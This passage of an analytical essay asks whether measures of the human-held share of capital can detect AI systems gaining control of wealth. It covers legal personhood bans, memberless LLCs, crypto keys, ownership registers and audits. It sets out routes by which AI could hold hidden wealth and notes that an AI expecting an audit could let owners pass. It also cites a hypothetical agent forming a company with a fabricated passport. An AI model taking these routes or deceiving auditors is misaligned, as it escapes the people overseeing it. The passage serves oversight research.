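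Any rule also becomes more disruptive the longer it is delayed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare an economy's dependence on AI to its dependence on a power grid, which nobody can switch off without immense harm. They expect people to lose the skills needed to take over again.

### Who directs investment today

The political theorist Chiara Cordelli thinks that nobody directs the world's capital, whereas the four-step argument seems to assume that owners direct it now and would lose that role. *What Is the Wrong of Capitalism?* (Cordelli 2025) starts from the fact that owning a factory is not enough to keep it working. Investors also have to expect it to make a profit, and each investor's expectation depends partly on guesses about what other investors expect.

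Cordelli's example is American manufacturing in the early 1980s. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply to fight inflation, and investors held on to their money instead of putting it into factories. Two million jobs disappeared from the industrial regions. The machines worked as well as before and the workers were still willing, but owning the factories had not given the owners the power to keep them open.

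In the lecture slides *Capitalism, Alienation, and the Rule of None*, Cordelli also argues that investors do not direct the economy as a group, because they compete with one another and have no procedure for making joint decisions. Large fund managers and the small savers whose money they invest want partly different things. Investors are divided even on climate policy, since some own oil and others own wind farms. And an investor who must cut costs to survive is as subject to the market as the workers who lose their jobs. Cordelli calls this the "rule of none".

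Cordelli objects that citizens cannot see their society as something they made together, and a thought experiment shows that good outcomes would not answer this objection. In it, a trustworthy and transparent machine makes the big decisions in someone's life, such as which career to follow and whether to have children, always for reasons the person could accept. Cordelli thinks the person has still lost something, because they had no part in making the life they lead.

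If Cordelli is right, people have collectively directed almost no investment in any year when the human-held share was close to 100 per cent. The share has therefore never measured collective direction, and AI could not take that direction away. Comparing an AI-run economy with a past in which people jointly directed their capital would exaggerate the loss.

But people can have influence without directing anything. If people stopped wanting beef, money would leave cattle farming without investors meeting to arrange it. The central bankers in Cordelli's own example could not choose which factories closed, but they had a great deal of influence because they changed how much the whole country invested. The point about lacking a joint procedure also applies better to millions of savers than to the six people who end up owning more than half of everything in the invented country of 1,000, because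 six people can meet.

The baseline is how much investment now responds when people's wants change. Competition among AI-run companies could weaken that response even if ownership stayed the same, because companies that sell mainly to one another depend less on what people buy. One test would be to compare today's economy with an AI-run one after the same change in taste, such as people wanting less beef, and measure whether as much money left cattle farms.

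## How the human share of capital could itself shrink

In the example of delegated wealth, people still owned everything after 50 years. The human-held share falls only if something other than a person acquires capital. Beren Millidge, who doubts that investors can control AI-run companies, also expects people's share of the economy to shrink, even if they start out owning all of it and nobody uses force. Millidge's evidence is what happened to Europe's landed aristocracy in the Industrial Revolution.

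### What happened to the landowners

Before industrialization, landowners held most of the capital and ran the government. Within one or two centuries they had become a minor force at best, even though canals, railways and factories all needed huge investment and they had seemed ideally placed to profit.

Millidge's first explanation is that capital changed form. It had mostly meant farmland, whose yield varied within a narrow, well-known range. Returns on factories and mines were much less predictable but far higher, and it was easier to build a second factory than to make more land, so industrialists overtook landowners despite starting with much less wealth. Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital too, and thinks that owning the old kinds may make it harder to switch to the new ones.

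A landowner could in principle have sold their land and bought a small share of every new company. Millidge doubts that anyone can do this while an economy's structure is changing, for the same reason Kulveit gave against index funds. Even specialists cannot invest in every new technology company in Silicon Valley. Many of the best young companies also need little outside money. An industrialist could start with a small loan and pay for the second factory from the profits of the first, so outsiders had no shares to buy.

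Landlords also lost the ability to judge what their land was worth to a tenant. They could take nearly all of a farm tenant's surplus in rent because yields were predictable, but an industrialist knew far better than the landlord what a factory would earn. Suppose ten industrialists each want a plot, which is worth £10 a year to the first, £20 to the second, and up to £100 to the tenth. A landlord who knew these figures could collect £550. A landlord who has to charge everyone the same rent can collect at most £300, for example by charging six tenants £50 each. Those six keep £150 between them, which they can invest.

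Companies that rent compute to independent AI agents might have the same problem. Davidson's argument that competition pushes AI pay down to the cost of compute holds for copies that all know the same things. An agent that found a use for compute that its rivals had missed would keep a surplus until they caught up.

Several readers objected to Millidge that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the survivors, and that conquest, revolution and land reform ruined many noble families elsewhere. Britain had only 322 English and Scottish peers in 1707, while eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles. Neither side had figures for what became of the class as a whole. Millidge's claim is also about the nobility's share of national wealth, and a family can stay rich while its share collapses. But the reply weakens the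 analogy too, because if revolutions did much of the damage, the history is poor evidence for a peaceful decline. Millidge maintains that the nobility declined peacefully in many countries.

The aristocrats lost their position to other people, so the human-held share of capital was 100 per cent in both 1750 and 1900. That share can fall only if some of the newcomers are AI systems that keep what they earn. Millidge concedes that companies have little direct reason to build such independent agents, since agents that follow human wishes are more useful to them, but expects some to appear through mistakes, hostile users or a gradual increase in autonomy.

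### How fast a leak works

Millidge argues that incumbents can keep their share of a growing economy only if they capture all new value. If 1 per cent goes to newcomers, the newcomers own 1 per cent of the capital in the next round, and the incumbents' share keeps shrinking geometrically.

The direction is right, but the decline would be much slower than 1 per cent a round, because the newcomers take 1 per cent of the growth and not of the whole. Let *g* be growth per round, and let *l* be the fraction of the gain on incumbents' capital that goes to newcomers. If everyone reinvests everything, the incumbents' capital grows by (1 − *l*)*g* while the total grows by *g*. Each round therefore multiplies their share by

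(1 + (1 − *l*)*g*) / (1 + *g*).

With *l* = 1 per cent and an economy that doubles every round, the human share is multiplied by 0.995 each round and halves in about 138 rounds. At 10 per cent growth it halves in about 760. At either growth rate, the economy would have to double more than a hundred times before the share halved, which is hard to imagine in any physical economy. If the share itself fell by 1 per cent each round, it would halve in 69 rounds.

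Millidge thinks incumbents probably capture less than half of new value today, as they did in the Industrial Revolution.

| Fraction of gains that leaks | Rounds to halve the share, *g* = 10% | Rounds to halve the share, *g* = 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 762 | 138 |
| 10% | 76 | 14 |
| 50% | 15 | 2.4 |

At a leak of 50 per cent, incumbents lose half their share by the time the economy has grown about four- or fivefold. But most newcomers today are human. If newcomers take half of all gains and AI systems receive a fiftieth of that half, the leak from the human-held share is only 1 per cent.

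That small transfer of gains to AI systems becomes dangerous once people spend some of their income, as owners who live on their capital must. Suppose AI systems start with nothing, receive 1 per cent of the gains on human capital, and reinvest everything. People spend part of the other 99 per cent and reinvest the rest.

| Fraction of their gains that people spend | Rounds until AI holds half, *g* = 10% | Rounds until AI holds half, *g* = 100% |
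|---|---|---|
| None | 762 | 138 |
| A fifth | 161 | 28 |
| Half | 84 | 14 |
| All | 48 | 7 |

If people spend half their gains and the economy's capital earns 10 per cent a round, human capital has grown about 58-fold by the time AI holds as much. People would be disempowered relative to AI but much richer than before. The leak only has to supply AI's first capital, after which AI's share grows mostly because AI saves more of its gains than people do. Without any leak or gift to AI, people would still own 100 per cent however much they spent.

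Millidge's decline also assumes that value leaks only from people to AI. If a government takes a fraction *k* of AI's gains and gives it to people, who reinvest everything, the human-held share stops falling when the two flows balance. It then equals *k* / (*l* + *k*), where *l* is the fraction of people's gains that leaks to AI. With a leak of 1 per cent and a tax of 9 per cent, the share settles at 90 per cent however fast the economy grows. Davidson's fallback tax could therefore be quite modest and still work, provided that AI systems cannot hide their gains or move them abroad.

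### Whether AI can hold anything

All these calculations assume that an AI system can own capital. Only a legal person can own property, make contracts and sue. A legal person is a human being or an entity, such as a company, that the law treats as a person. American law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons.

Some US state legislators want to prevent AI from gaining legal personhood. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts 12 states where they have introduced bills to do so since 2022, and four that have enacted them: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Idaho's law, *Personhood Status* in the Idaho Code (2022), denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Utah's, *Legal personhood restricted* in the Utah Code (2024), forbids government bodies to recognise AI, the weather or astronomical objects as legal persons.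 In April 2026, Tennessee's law, tracked in FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), excluded AI, algorithms, software and machines from the definition of "person" in the state's code.

According to AI Frontiers, these laws will probably have little immediate effect, because AI systems had no rights to lose. They mainly stop judges from granting any. They also leave open whether an AI system may run a company, which is a legal person.

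Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, thinks that American law already allows this. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, uses the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible kind of company whose owners are called members and whose internal rules are set out in an operating agreement:

1. A founder sets up an LLC and is its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a certain software system decides.
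3. The founder transfers the system's hardware and intellectual property to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

The LLC can then own a house or sign a contract, and no person inside it has the power to overrule the software. Under the model act behind more than twenty states' LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. But Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, points out that the operating agreement can change this default. New York's statute allows 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides.

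The lawyer Matthew Scherer objected that courts would not let an LLC continue once its only member had left, because legislators never meant the statutes to work that way. Bayern offers a variant that avoids the problem. The founder sets up two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both. Each company then has the other as its owner on record, and no person owns either.

Bayern also doubts that anyone would be able to challenge such a company. Someone who sells it a house has no right to see its operating agreement, and could hardly keep the money and demand the house back on the grounds that software ran the company. One permissive state would be enough for these companies to operate across the country, since American states generally leave a company's internal arrangements to the state where it was formed. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, wrote that the survival of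 the human race may depend on rejecting the premises of Bayern's argument. Bayern agrees that legislatures could repeal the statutes that make such companies possible.

An AI system can hold cryptocurrency without going through a company. A wallet is in practice a secret number, the private key, and the network accepts any payment validly signed with that key, regardless of who signed it. Software can generate a key itself and never reveal it to anyone. A court might rule that the coins belong to the person who launched the software, but that person could not move them without the key.

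An AI system that holds cryptocurrency still needs sellers, above all of compute. *How to Count AIs* argues that sellers would generally prefer a customer with a legal identity, because they could enforce a contract with it. This preference would slow the growth of hidden AI wealth, but sellers who are paid in advance have less need to enforce contracts.

### Companies made for AI managers

The same study proposes making AI agents' dealings visible through a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. The A-corp could hold property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Its owner would give an AI manager a cryptographic key, and the law would treat any action signed with that key as the company's own.

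The manager could issue limited permissions to other AI systems, for example letting one spend up to $100 and another only read files. A public registry would list every A-corp's owners and keys, so a bank could check in a fraction of a second whether an agent was authorized to make a payment. Eventually the law would require AI agents to act publicly only through registered A-corps, and businesses to check their credentials. Owners would normally have limited liability, as in other companies.

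*How to Count AIs* defends this arrangement as a way to deter AI systems. Fining an owner who could not have prevented the harm achieves little, but an AI manager that needs the company's money and compute to pursue its goals has a reason to avoid losing them in a lawsuit, whether or not it cares about the law.

The study also considers an owner and an AI manager who want different things. The owner could take all the money out and close the company. But if the company were profitable, the owner might do better to pay the AI a kind of salary by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own ends. Suppose the owner of a $100 million A-corp lets the AI use $10 million for its own goals. Registers would still show a human-held share of 100 per cent, although a tenth of the capital served the AI's goals with the owner's consent.

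Critics could object that A-corps speed up gradual disempowerment by helping AI to accumulate resources. *How to Count AIs* answers that AI will take over much of the economy anyway, and that without A-corps the returns may go to a few developers. Governments could tax A-corps, perhaps with less harm to the economy than taxing people, since AI systems may not respond by working less. Voters could also keep AI out of critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only if it had a good record. This answer is reasonable on inequality but weaker on disempowerment, because it depends on voters being able to restrain a sector that might by then supply most of the state's revenue.

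### What a ban does to the figure

Ohio's *H. B. No. 469*, which was still pending in June 2026, would impose a much broader ban than the four enacted laws. It would stop AI systems from owning or controlling any property, including digital assets, and from serving as a director, officer or manager of a company. It would also attribute all assets that an AI system generates or manages to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation".

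Under this rule AI's recorded share of capital is zero by definition. If AI systems ran half the businesses in Ohio, ignored their owners and spent the profits as they liked, the law would still attribute every dollar to someone else. The human-held share would stay at 100 per cent, just as it would if the owners directed everything, so it is no evidence of whether people still have influence.

The figure would also mislead in comparisons between states, because a difference in law alone could change it. If a neighbouring state had the same companies, run in the same way, but allowed LLCs without members, and these held a tenth of its capital, its human-held share might be 90 per cent against Ohio's 100, depending on how official statistics classify owners.

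Even under the Ohio bill, the human share could fall below 100 per cent, because the bill defines a "person" to include any entity that Ohio recognises as a legal person. If an LLC without members operated an AI system, the assets might be attributed to the LLC, with no human behind it. The bill's ban on AI managers would make such a company harder to form in Ohio, but it might be formed in another state.

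The ban is still useful, mainly because it takes away the initial capital on which AI's growth in the tables depends, at least where the law can be enforced. A human owner with a legal claim can also go to court, demand the profits, sell the business or close it. This control is valuable even if the owner rarely uses it, and an LLC without members has no such owner.

A ban can also keep people answerable for harm. The Ohio bill would make owners and users responsible for damage their AI systems cause, even if the systems are described as "aligned". It would also let victims sue a parent company that had deliberately left its AI subsidiary without enough money to pay. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports on a proposal with a similar aim, to prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

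Laws that deny AI systems legal status or ownership also have drawbacks. AI Frontiers argues that a powerful AI system might accumulate wealth without legal status, and that denying it that status could make good behaviour harder to reward. *How to Count AIs* predicts that AI systems barred from open ownership would look for less visible ways to get resources. If so, a ban would lead to some AI wealth being held in crypto wallets and under the names of cooperative humans, where regulators would have more trouble finding it. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) adds that such laws close the question permanently while research on AI minds is still under way.

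Legislators could keep much of the benefit of a full ban on AI ownership with narrower rules, such as barring AI systems from bank accounts or the stock market, as AI Frontiers suggests. Either kind of ban depends on inspectors looking past the recorded owner for assets that nobody could spend, sell or recover without an AI system's cooperation. The number of such assets could rise under a ban while the human-held share stayed at 100 per cent.

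## What national accounts and ownership registers can show

An analyst looking for assets that no person can spend, sell or recover would probably start with national accounts and beneficial ownership registers. National accounts add up a country's income and wealth, and economists studying inequality have developed ways to divide those totals among its people. Beneficial ownership registers list the natural persons who ultimately own or control each company, and governments set them up mainly to catch money launderers. Both groups could take for granted that a person ultimately owned or controlled every asset, and they wrote that assumption into their rules.

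### How researchers divide national income among people

Statistical offices publish totals, such as the profits of all companies, but these don't show who receives the money. Distributional national accounts assign all national income to individuals, in amounts that add up to the official total. *Distributional National Accounts Guidelines* (Chancel, Flores and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the World Inequality Database. Researchers begin with tax returns, which capture the very rich well, and use surveys for people whose incomes are too low to appear in them. They then estimate the income that appears on nobody's return, assign it to people by a rule, and scale the results to match the national totals.

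The rules for assigning income to people matter a great deal, because much income never appears on an individual's tax return. In the United States in 2019, income on individual returns, excluding capital gains, was only 58 per cent of national income (Piketty, Saez and Zucman, 2026, *Income Inequality in the United States*). Researchers had to decide how to assign the other 42 per cent.

Part of people's recorded income consists of profits that companies retain instead of paying out as dividends. The guidelines assign these profits to the shareholders. If a company earns $10 billion and pays no dividend, the accounts record $100 million of income for someone who owns 1 per cent of it, although that person receives no cash. This is reasonable for measuring inequality, because the shares normally gain value. But an AI-run company could keep all its profits for decades and ignore its shareholders'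 wishes while still adding to people's recorded income.

To divide retained profits correctly, researchers would need to know who owns each company. In the United States they generally can't find out, even with the government's internal data. Piketty and colleagues therefore estimate people's shareholdings from their reported dividends and their gains from selling assets, weighted equally. For the 400 richest Americans, they correct these estimates with the Forbes list, which draws on the holdings that company insiders must disclose. Without that correction, Jeff Bezos would have seemed to own very little in 2019, because Amazon paid no dividend and he sold few shares relative to his holding.

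Income earned inside pension funds and retirement accounts, another 6.7 per cent of American national income in 2019, goes to the people with claims on those assets. Chancel and colleagues leave out pensions that a government has promised but not set money aside for, because nobody can sell such a promise. An OECD working paper, *Distribution of household wealth in line with national accounts*, uses the United States to show how much workplace pensions affect the top 1 per cent's share of wealth.

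Researchers can also estimate wealth from income, a method they call capitalisation. If they know the total of some kind of asset and the income it pays, they can work out the average return and divide each person's income by it:

wealth = income / average rate of return.

In the example economy that Chancel and colleagues use, households hold 1,120 in deposits, bonds and similar assets and receive 49 in interest, a return of about 4.4 per cent. Capitalisation applies this return to every household, so it estimates that a household reporting €1,000 of interest owns about €23,000 of these assets. The method gives wrong estimates if returns differ between rich and poor. If that household earned 8.8 per cent, it would own only about €11,400, half the estimated amount.

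### How concentrated ownership is, and how far experts disagree

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, calculates the same kind of figure differently. Its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that it combines quarterly national balance sheets with a detailed household survey that it runs every three years. Staff first make the definitions in the two sources match. They then estimate each group's share of every type of asset for the quarters between and after surveys, and use these shares to divide the national totals among the groups.

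By this method, the richest 1 per cent of American households held 31.7 per cent of household wealth in the third quarter of 2025, which Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) calls the highest share since the Second World War. Their wealth came to about $55 trillion, nearly as much as the bottom 90 per cent held. The richest 0.1 per cent held $25.1 trillion in early 2026, according to the series *Net Worth Held by the Top 0.1% (99.9th to 100th Wealth Percentiles)* in FRED, the central bank's public database.

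Company shares are more concentrated than wealth as a whole. The table combines Federal Reserve series on directly held shares and mutual funds for the third quarter of 2025. FRED's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* and *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the 90th to 99th* give the dollar amounts for the top two groups. FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held* gives the next group's percentage, and ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth* gives the figure for the poorer half. The top two percentages are calculated from the others.

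| Households, by wealth | Value held | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | $28.3 trillion | about 50% |
| Next 9% | $20.9 trillion | about 37% |
| Next 40% | about $6.5 trillion | 11.6% |
| Poorer half | about $0.6 trillion | about 1% |

Experts disagree about how much of national income the richest Americans receive. Piketty and colleagues put the top 1 per cent's share of pre-tax income at 19.0 per cent in 2019. Gerald Auten and David Splinter, who also start from tax returns and divide up the whole of national income, put it at 13.8 per cent. The gap between the two estimates grew from 1.4 percentage points in 1979 to 5.2 in 2019, so the two teams also disagree about how much inequality has grown. After taxes and government transfers, their estimates for 2019 are 15 and 9 per cent, according to Brookings' *Measuring income inequality*.

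A tax rule is the largest single cause of the disagreement over the top 1 per cent's income share. An American partnership can deduct the cost of a building or machine faster than it wears out, so its taxable profit is smaller than its real profit. In 2019 the difference came to 2.2 per cent of national income. Piketty and colleagues assign it to people who report partnership profits or losses, which gives 65 per cent of it to the top 1 per cent. Auten and Splinter assign it mostly to people who report depreciation on their own returns, who are overwhelmingly sole traders, which gives the top 1 per cent 11 per cent of it. The choice changes the top 1 per cent's share of national income by 0.022 × (0.65 − 0.11), or about 1.2 percentage points.

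The comment by Piketty and colleagues presents their own side of this dispute. Their point about partnerships is strong, since sole traders claim hardly any of the excess deductions. They accept that, given the available data, people can legitimately disagree about how to treat retained profits. Clarke and Kopczuk (2025) describe the underlying trade-off in *Measuring Income Inequality*. Tax data can be linked to identifiable people but cover a shrinking share of income, whereas broader measures cover all income but are harder to assign to individuals.

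Researchers could not identify the partners who received 11 per cent of partnerships' ordinary business income in 2011. Later work found that most of these partners were foreign companies in tax havens. When Piketty and colleagues divide up partnerships' untaxed income, they assume that the part they can't trace has the same kinds of owners as the part they can. Both teams' methods would give the same reassuring answer about the human-held share, because the teams disagree only about which people receive the income.

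### Why the accounts always find an owner

Countries draw up their accounts under a common UN manual, the System of National Accounts. *Estimation of Global Wealth Aggregates in WID* (2026) lists the six sectors into which the 2008 version sorts everyone who can own something. Five are domestic: households, non-profit institutions serving households, financial corporations, other corporations and government. The sixth is the rest of the world. A corporation can own assets, but its shares appear in turn among the assets of whoever holds them. Chancel and colleagues therefore count a country's wealth at market prices as the sum of what households, non-profits and government own. In their example economy this gives

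4,500 + 210 + 412 = 5,122.

Households own about 88 per cent of the total, directly or through companies. Charities and governments own the rest, so counting them as human holders makes the human-held share 100 per cent. An AI system's holdings would not be listed separately.

Some accounts count unidentified owners as households. In its national balance sheets, the Federal Reserve estimates households' shareholdings largely by subtracting other sectors' known holdings from the total value of shares. If a company with no human owner bought shares and no other sector's figures included them, they would be counted as household holdings.

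One country's foreign asset is another's foreign liability, so countries' net foreign positions should sum to zero. In official statistics the sum is negative, which means that some assets have no recorded owner. The usual explanation, and a good one, is that rich people hide money offshore. Chancel and colleagues attribute the missing wealth to countries by a proportional rule. If AI systems held wealth in hidden accounts, the same rule would assign it to countries as if it belonged to their residents.

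A new version of the manual gives AI more attention without changing this. The UN Economic and Social Council's resolution of June 2025, *System of National Accounts 2025*, presents the new version as a response to globalisation and digitalisation, among other developments. According to Dinero's *IMF introduces new economic standards to better measure digital assets*, the new version gives a standard definition of AI and recommends that countries develop indicators for it. It treats AI as a kind of software, which people and companies produce, buy and own. The United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* records that one respondent complained that the draft's section on AI did not mention AI services, and that the editors proposed adding them to the paragraph on cloud computing. These changes should help statisticians measure how much AI an economy has, but they don't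 help anyone find capital that AI systems hold.

### Company wealth that belongs to nobody

One item in the accounts has no owner. A company's book value is what it owns minus what it owes to anyone except its shareholders, and its market value is what its shares are worth. Suppose a company has a book value of 100 and a market value of 80. Its shareholders' wealth includes 80, and no person's wealth includes the remaining 20. Chancel and colleagues call this residual corporate wealth:

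residual corporate wealth = book value − market value = 100 − 80 = 20.

The ratio of market to book value, 0.8 here, is known as Tobin's Q. The residual is positive when Q is below one, as it often has been in Germany, Japan and France. Chancel and colleagues suggest that statisticians may have mismeasured one of the two values. They also suggest that shareholders have to share power with other groups, such as workers, and can't easily sell off everything the company owns. A buyer would pay less than 100 for a company if they couldn't fully use its assets.

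If that second explanation is right, the residual might also reveal that owners are losing control of capital to AI systems. This is an inference from how the accounts work, and Chancel and colleagues do not propose it. If the owner of a $100 million company lets an AI manager use $10 million of it for the AI's own ends, a buyer who knew of the arrangement and could not end it would offer about $90 million. The missing $10 million would appear as a residual, even though the register still listed a human as owner of the whole company.

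A company with no members would be the extreme case. Nobody holds a claim on its 100 of assets, so all 100 should be residual. That would happen only if statisticians recorded its shares as worthless. They usually have to estimate the value of unlisted companies, and if they assigned the estimate to households, the residual would disappear.

In a national total, other companies could easily hide the signal:

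| Company | Book value | Market value | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer whose AI manager spends a fifth of its assets on its own aims | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Software company with valuable know-how missing from its books | 100 | 250 | −150 |
| Both together | 200 | 330 | −130 |

In the example economy, the book value of all corporations is 1,928 and their market value is 2,752, so the residual is −824. The residual would probably be even lower in an economy full of AI companies, because investors pay for software and expected profits that are not recorded in the books.

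Share prices also reflect only what investors know. If the manufacturer's AI hid its spending, the shares might still trade at 100. And an AI-run company that earned excellent profits without human direction would be worth more than its book value, because investors would expect to be paid. The residual could show that owners are losing money they are entitled to, but not that they have stopped choosing what the company does. It would be most useful for comparing similar companies before and after some of them handed management to AI. If only the companies that did so traded at a growing discount, investors might have begun to doubt that the assets were still being used for their benefit.

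### What a register does when it finds no owner

Registers of beneficial owners record people directly, so they might seem better suited to finding a company without one. Most follow the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Its rules for identifying a company's owner form a cascade, in which each step applies only if the one before it fails:

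1. Look for natural persons with a controlling ownership interest. Countries commonly set the threshold at 25 per cent.
2. If there are none, or if it is doubtful that they are the real owners, look for anyone who controls the company by other means, such as a right to appoint its directors.
3. If there is still nobody, identify the person who holds the position of senior managing official.

The second step can identify owners who fall below the percentage threshold. In the chain of three 51 per cent stakes, the owner's 13 per cent claim to the last company's income is below it, but the owner still belongs on the register because they control the company.

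The third step is the problem for anyone measuring human influence. If software runs a company and nobody owns it, an official who follows the cascade will move on to the third step and write down the name of whoever holds the top post. Countries differ in how they treat that name:

| Rules | Who counts as an owner | What the record contains if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive of 2015 | Anyone with more than 25%, or control by other means | The senior managing official, as beneficial owner |
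| EU regulation, applying from July 2027 | Anyone with 25% or more, or control by other means | A statement that there is no owner or that the company could not determine one, with reasons, and the names of senior managing officials |
| United Kingdom | Anyone with more than 25% of shares or votes, power to appoint most directors, or other significant control | A statement that the company has no such person |
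| United States, before the 2025 exemption | Anyone with at least 25%, or substantial control, which every senior officer has | In practice always at least one person |

Under the 2015 directive and the old American rules, a human name appears whether or not a human directs the company. In Dahl's terms, the difference in the probability of finding a name is zero, so the name does not show who is in charge.

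The British rules and the new European ones at least allow a company to report that nobody is above the ownership threshold. This is still ambiguous, because a café owned equally by five friends would report the same. British law also requires every company to have at least one human director, so the public record always includes a human name.

Andres Knobel, a researcher at the campaign group Tax Justice Network, expects AI to make the concept of beneficial ownership increasingly obsolete. In *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025), Knobel imagines an AI agent told only to design the most appealing shoe. To test the design, the agent decides to sell shoes and sets up a company online with an invented name and a fabricated passport picture. In Estonia, forming a company online takes less than two hours. Knobel thinks such "humanless companies" may already exist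 without anyone having checked.

Knobel proposes that every company should have at least one human whose identity an official has confirmed, preferably in person and in the country where the company is formed. Officials would repeat the check whenever ownership changed, so that an AI system could not avoid it by buying an existing company. The check would also stop two companies from owning each other with no human behind them, the structure Bayern describes.

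Requiring every company to register a verified human would be good for accountability, since courts would have somebody to hold liable. But it would make measurement worse, because even companies that no human directs would have a human on their registers. A register could avoid this by recording separately who owns the company, who runs it and who has merely agreed to answer for it. That would still depend on honest entries, and some owners pay others to stand in for them.

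### How complete and accurate the registers are

Ownership registers leave out many of the most important companies. Listed companies are usually exempt because they disclose large shareholdings elsewhere. The original American rules also exempted companies with more than 20 full-time employees in the United States, more than $5 million in revenue and a physical office there. An AI-run company with hardly any staff would not have qualified for that exemption, whatever its revenue, so the rules would have covered it, though probably not by design.

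Where companies do report, accuracy has been poor. In 2022 the FATF reported that 52 per cent of the countries it had assessed had the laws and structures needed to understand and verify who owned companies, but only 9 per cent were effective overall. *The Companies We Keep* (2018), by the campaign group Global Witness, found that the British register listed about 4,000 owners under the age of two and hundreds of companies that appeared to own themselves in a circle. *Catch Me If You Can* (2023), by Arun Advani and colleagues, examined the separate British register of foreign companies that own property. For 71 per cent of the properties, information on the beneficial owners was missing or closed to the public, partly because the register withheld details of trusts.

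Most of these errors probably reflect carelessness, or people hiding their ownership from other people. But the register accepted entries that could not have been true, including infant owners and circular ownership. An AI system would have had little difficulty registering under a plausible invented name.

Under a 2023 law, Britain requires new directors and people with significant control to verify their identity with the companies registry. The requirement took effect in November 2025, with a year's transition for existing ones. It should make invented people much rarer on the register, but it doesn't establish that the named person owns the shares or has ever taken a decision.

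### Who can look at them

Access to registers of company owners has become harder in Europe and almost pointless in the United States. A 2018 EU law opened member states' registers to the public, but in November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down that provision as a disproportionate interference with privacy and the protection of personal data. Several countries then closed their registers to the public. A directive adopted in 2024 restores access for people with a legitimate interest, including journalists, campaign groups and academics whose work is connected with preventing money laundering and related crimes. Member states had until July 2026 to put the access rules into national law. Economists who want to count companies without human owners might have to show that their work has this connection.

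The American government has stopped collecting ownership information from domestic companies. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, which kept the data confidential but could share them with investigators. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all domestic companies. Only about 20,000 foreign companies still had to report, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. A final rule in August 2026 made the exemption permanent.

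In *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), the U.S. Treasury presented the change as relief for millions of law-abiding small businesses and announced that it would delete what Americans had already reported. Foreign companies still on the register must name only their foreign owners. Randall (2026), in *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn*, reports that 99.9 per cent of companies are now exempt.

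A coalition of mostly Democratic-led states sued on 27 October. Singh (2026), *Trump administration sued over rollback of corporate ownership reporting rules*, gives the number as 21 states and the District of Columbia, while Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* gives it as 20 and the District. The states argue that the government cannot rewrite a law by regulation and that deleting the data would break federal record-keeping rules. If they lose and the Treasury deletes the data, the federal government will no longer have a national list on which a domestic LLC without members could appear.

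### What data would make these sources useful

Piketty and colleagues want a comprehensive shareholder registry that links every American business to its ultimate owners. Researchers already use such links in France, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. A registry would replace many of the rules that specialists in American incomes disagree about, and it could trace retained profits to actual shareholders. To be informative about AI, it would also have to be able to record that a business has no ultimate owner.

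Statisticians could publish the human-held share as a range instead of a single figure. If they trace 90 per cent of a country's capital to people and 2 per cent to entities with no human behind them, and can't trace the other 8 per cent, the human-held share is between 90 and 98 per cent. If the untraced part grew to 20 per cent while the part with no human behind it stayed at 2 per cent, the range would be 78 to 98 per cent. A method that assigned all untraced capital to households would give 98 per cent both times, which would hide the growth in untraced capital.

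Registers could also record why a company has no named owner. It might have many small shareholders, refuse to answer, or have no members, and only the last is direct evidence that something other than people holds the capital. Registers could also record when a named owner last voted, replaced a director or took money out. An owner who has done none of these things in ten years may be content, but a sharp rise in the number of such owners would help researchers decide where to investigate.

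The best check on a register would be a random audit. Officials could pick 1,000 AI-run companies and ask each recorded owner to make a change that only a person in control could make, such as replacing a manager's access to the bank account. If all 1,000 succeeded, the true failure rate would probably be below 0.3 per cent, because at that rate a sample of 1,000 would contain no failures only about one time in twenty (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An AI system that expected the test could let the owner pass, so auditors would also need to ask for changes that leave the company worse off, and return later to check whether they had lasted.

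American national accounts already include estimates of hidden income based on the tax authority's audits of a random sample of taxpayers. Piketty and colleagues point out that these audits look closely at sole traders but leave partnerships and closely held corporations largely unexamined. An audit of who controls companies would have to spend most of its effort on the complicated ones.

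## Nominee shareholders and variable interest entities

Many countries cap foreign ownership in certain industries, and some foreign investors have used complicated company structures to gain control there without appearing as majority owners. Laws against AI ownership, such as the Ohio bill, could likewise lead to companies whose registered owners are human but do not control them.

### Shares held in someone else's name

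A nominee is a person or firm recorded as the holder of shares on behalf of someone else. Many nominees are lawful. Stockbrokers, for example, often hold their customers' shares in the name of a nominee company to make trading simpler. Others exist to get around a law.

Thailand's Foreign Business Act of 1999 treats a company as foreign if foreigners hold half or more of its shares, and a foreign company needs permission to run many kinds of business, including restaurants. An investor from abroad who wants a Thai restaurant to herself, without asking for permission, might proceed like this:

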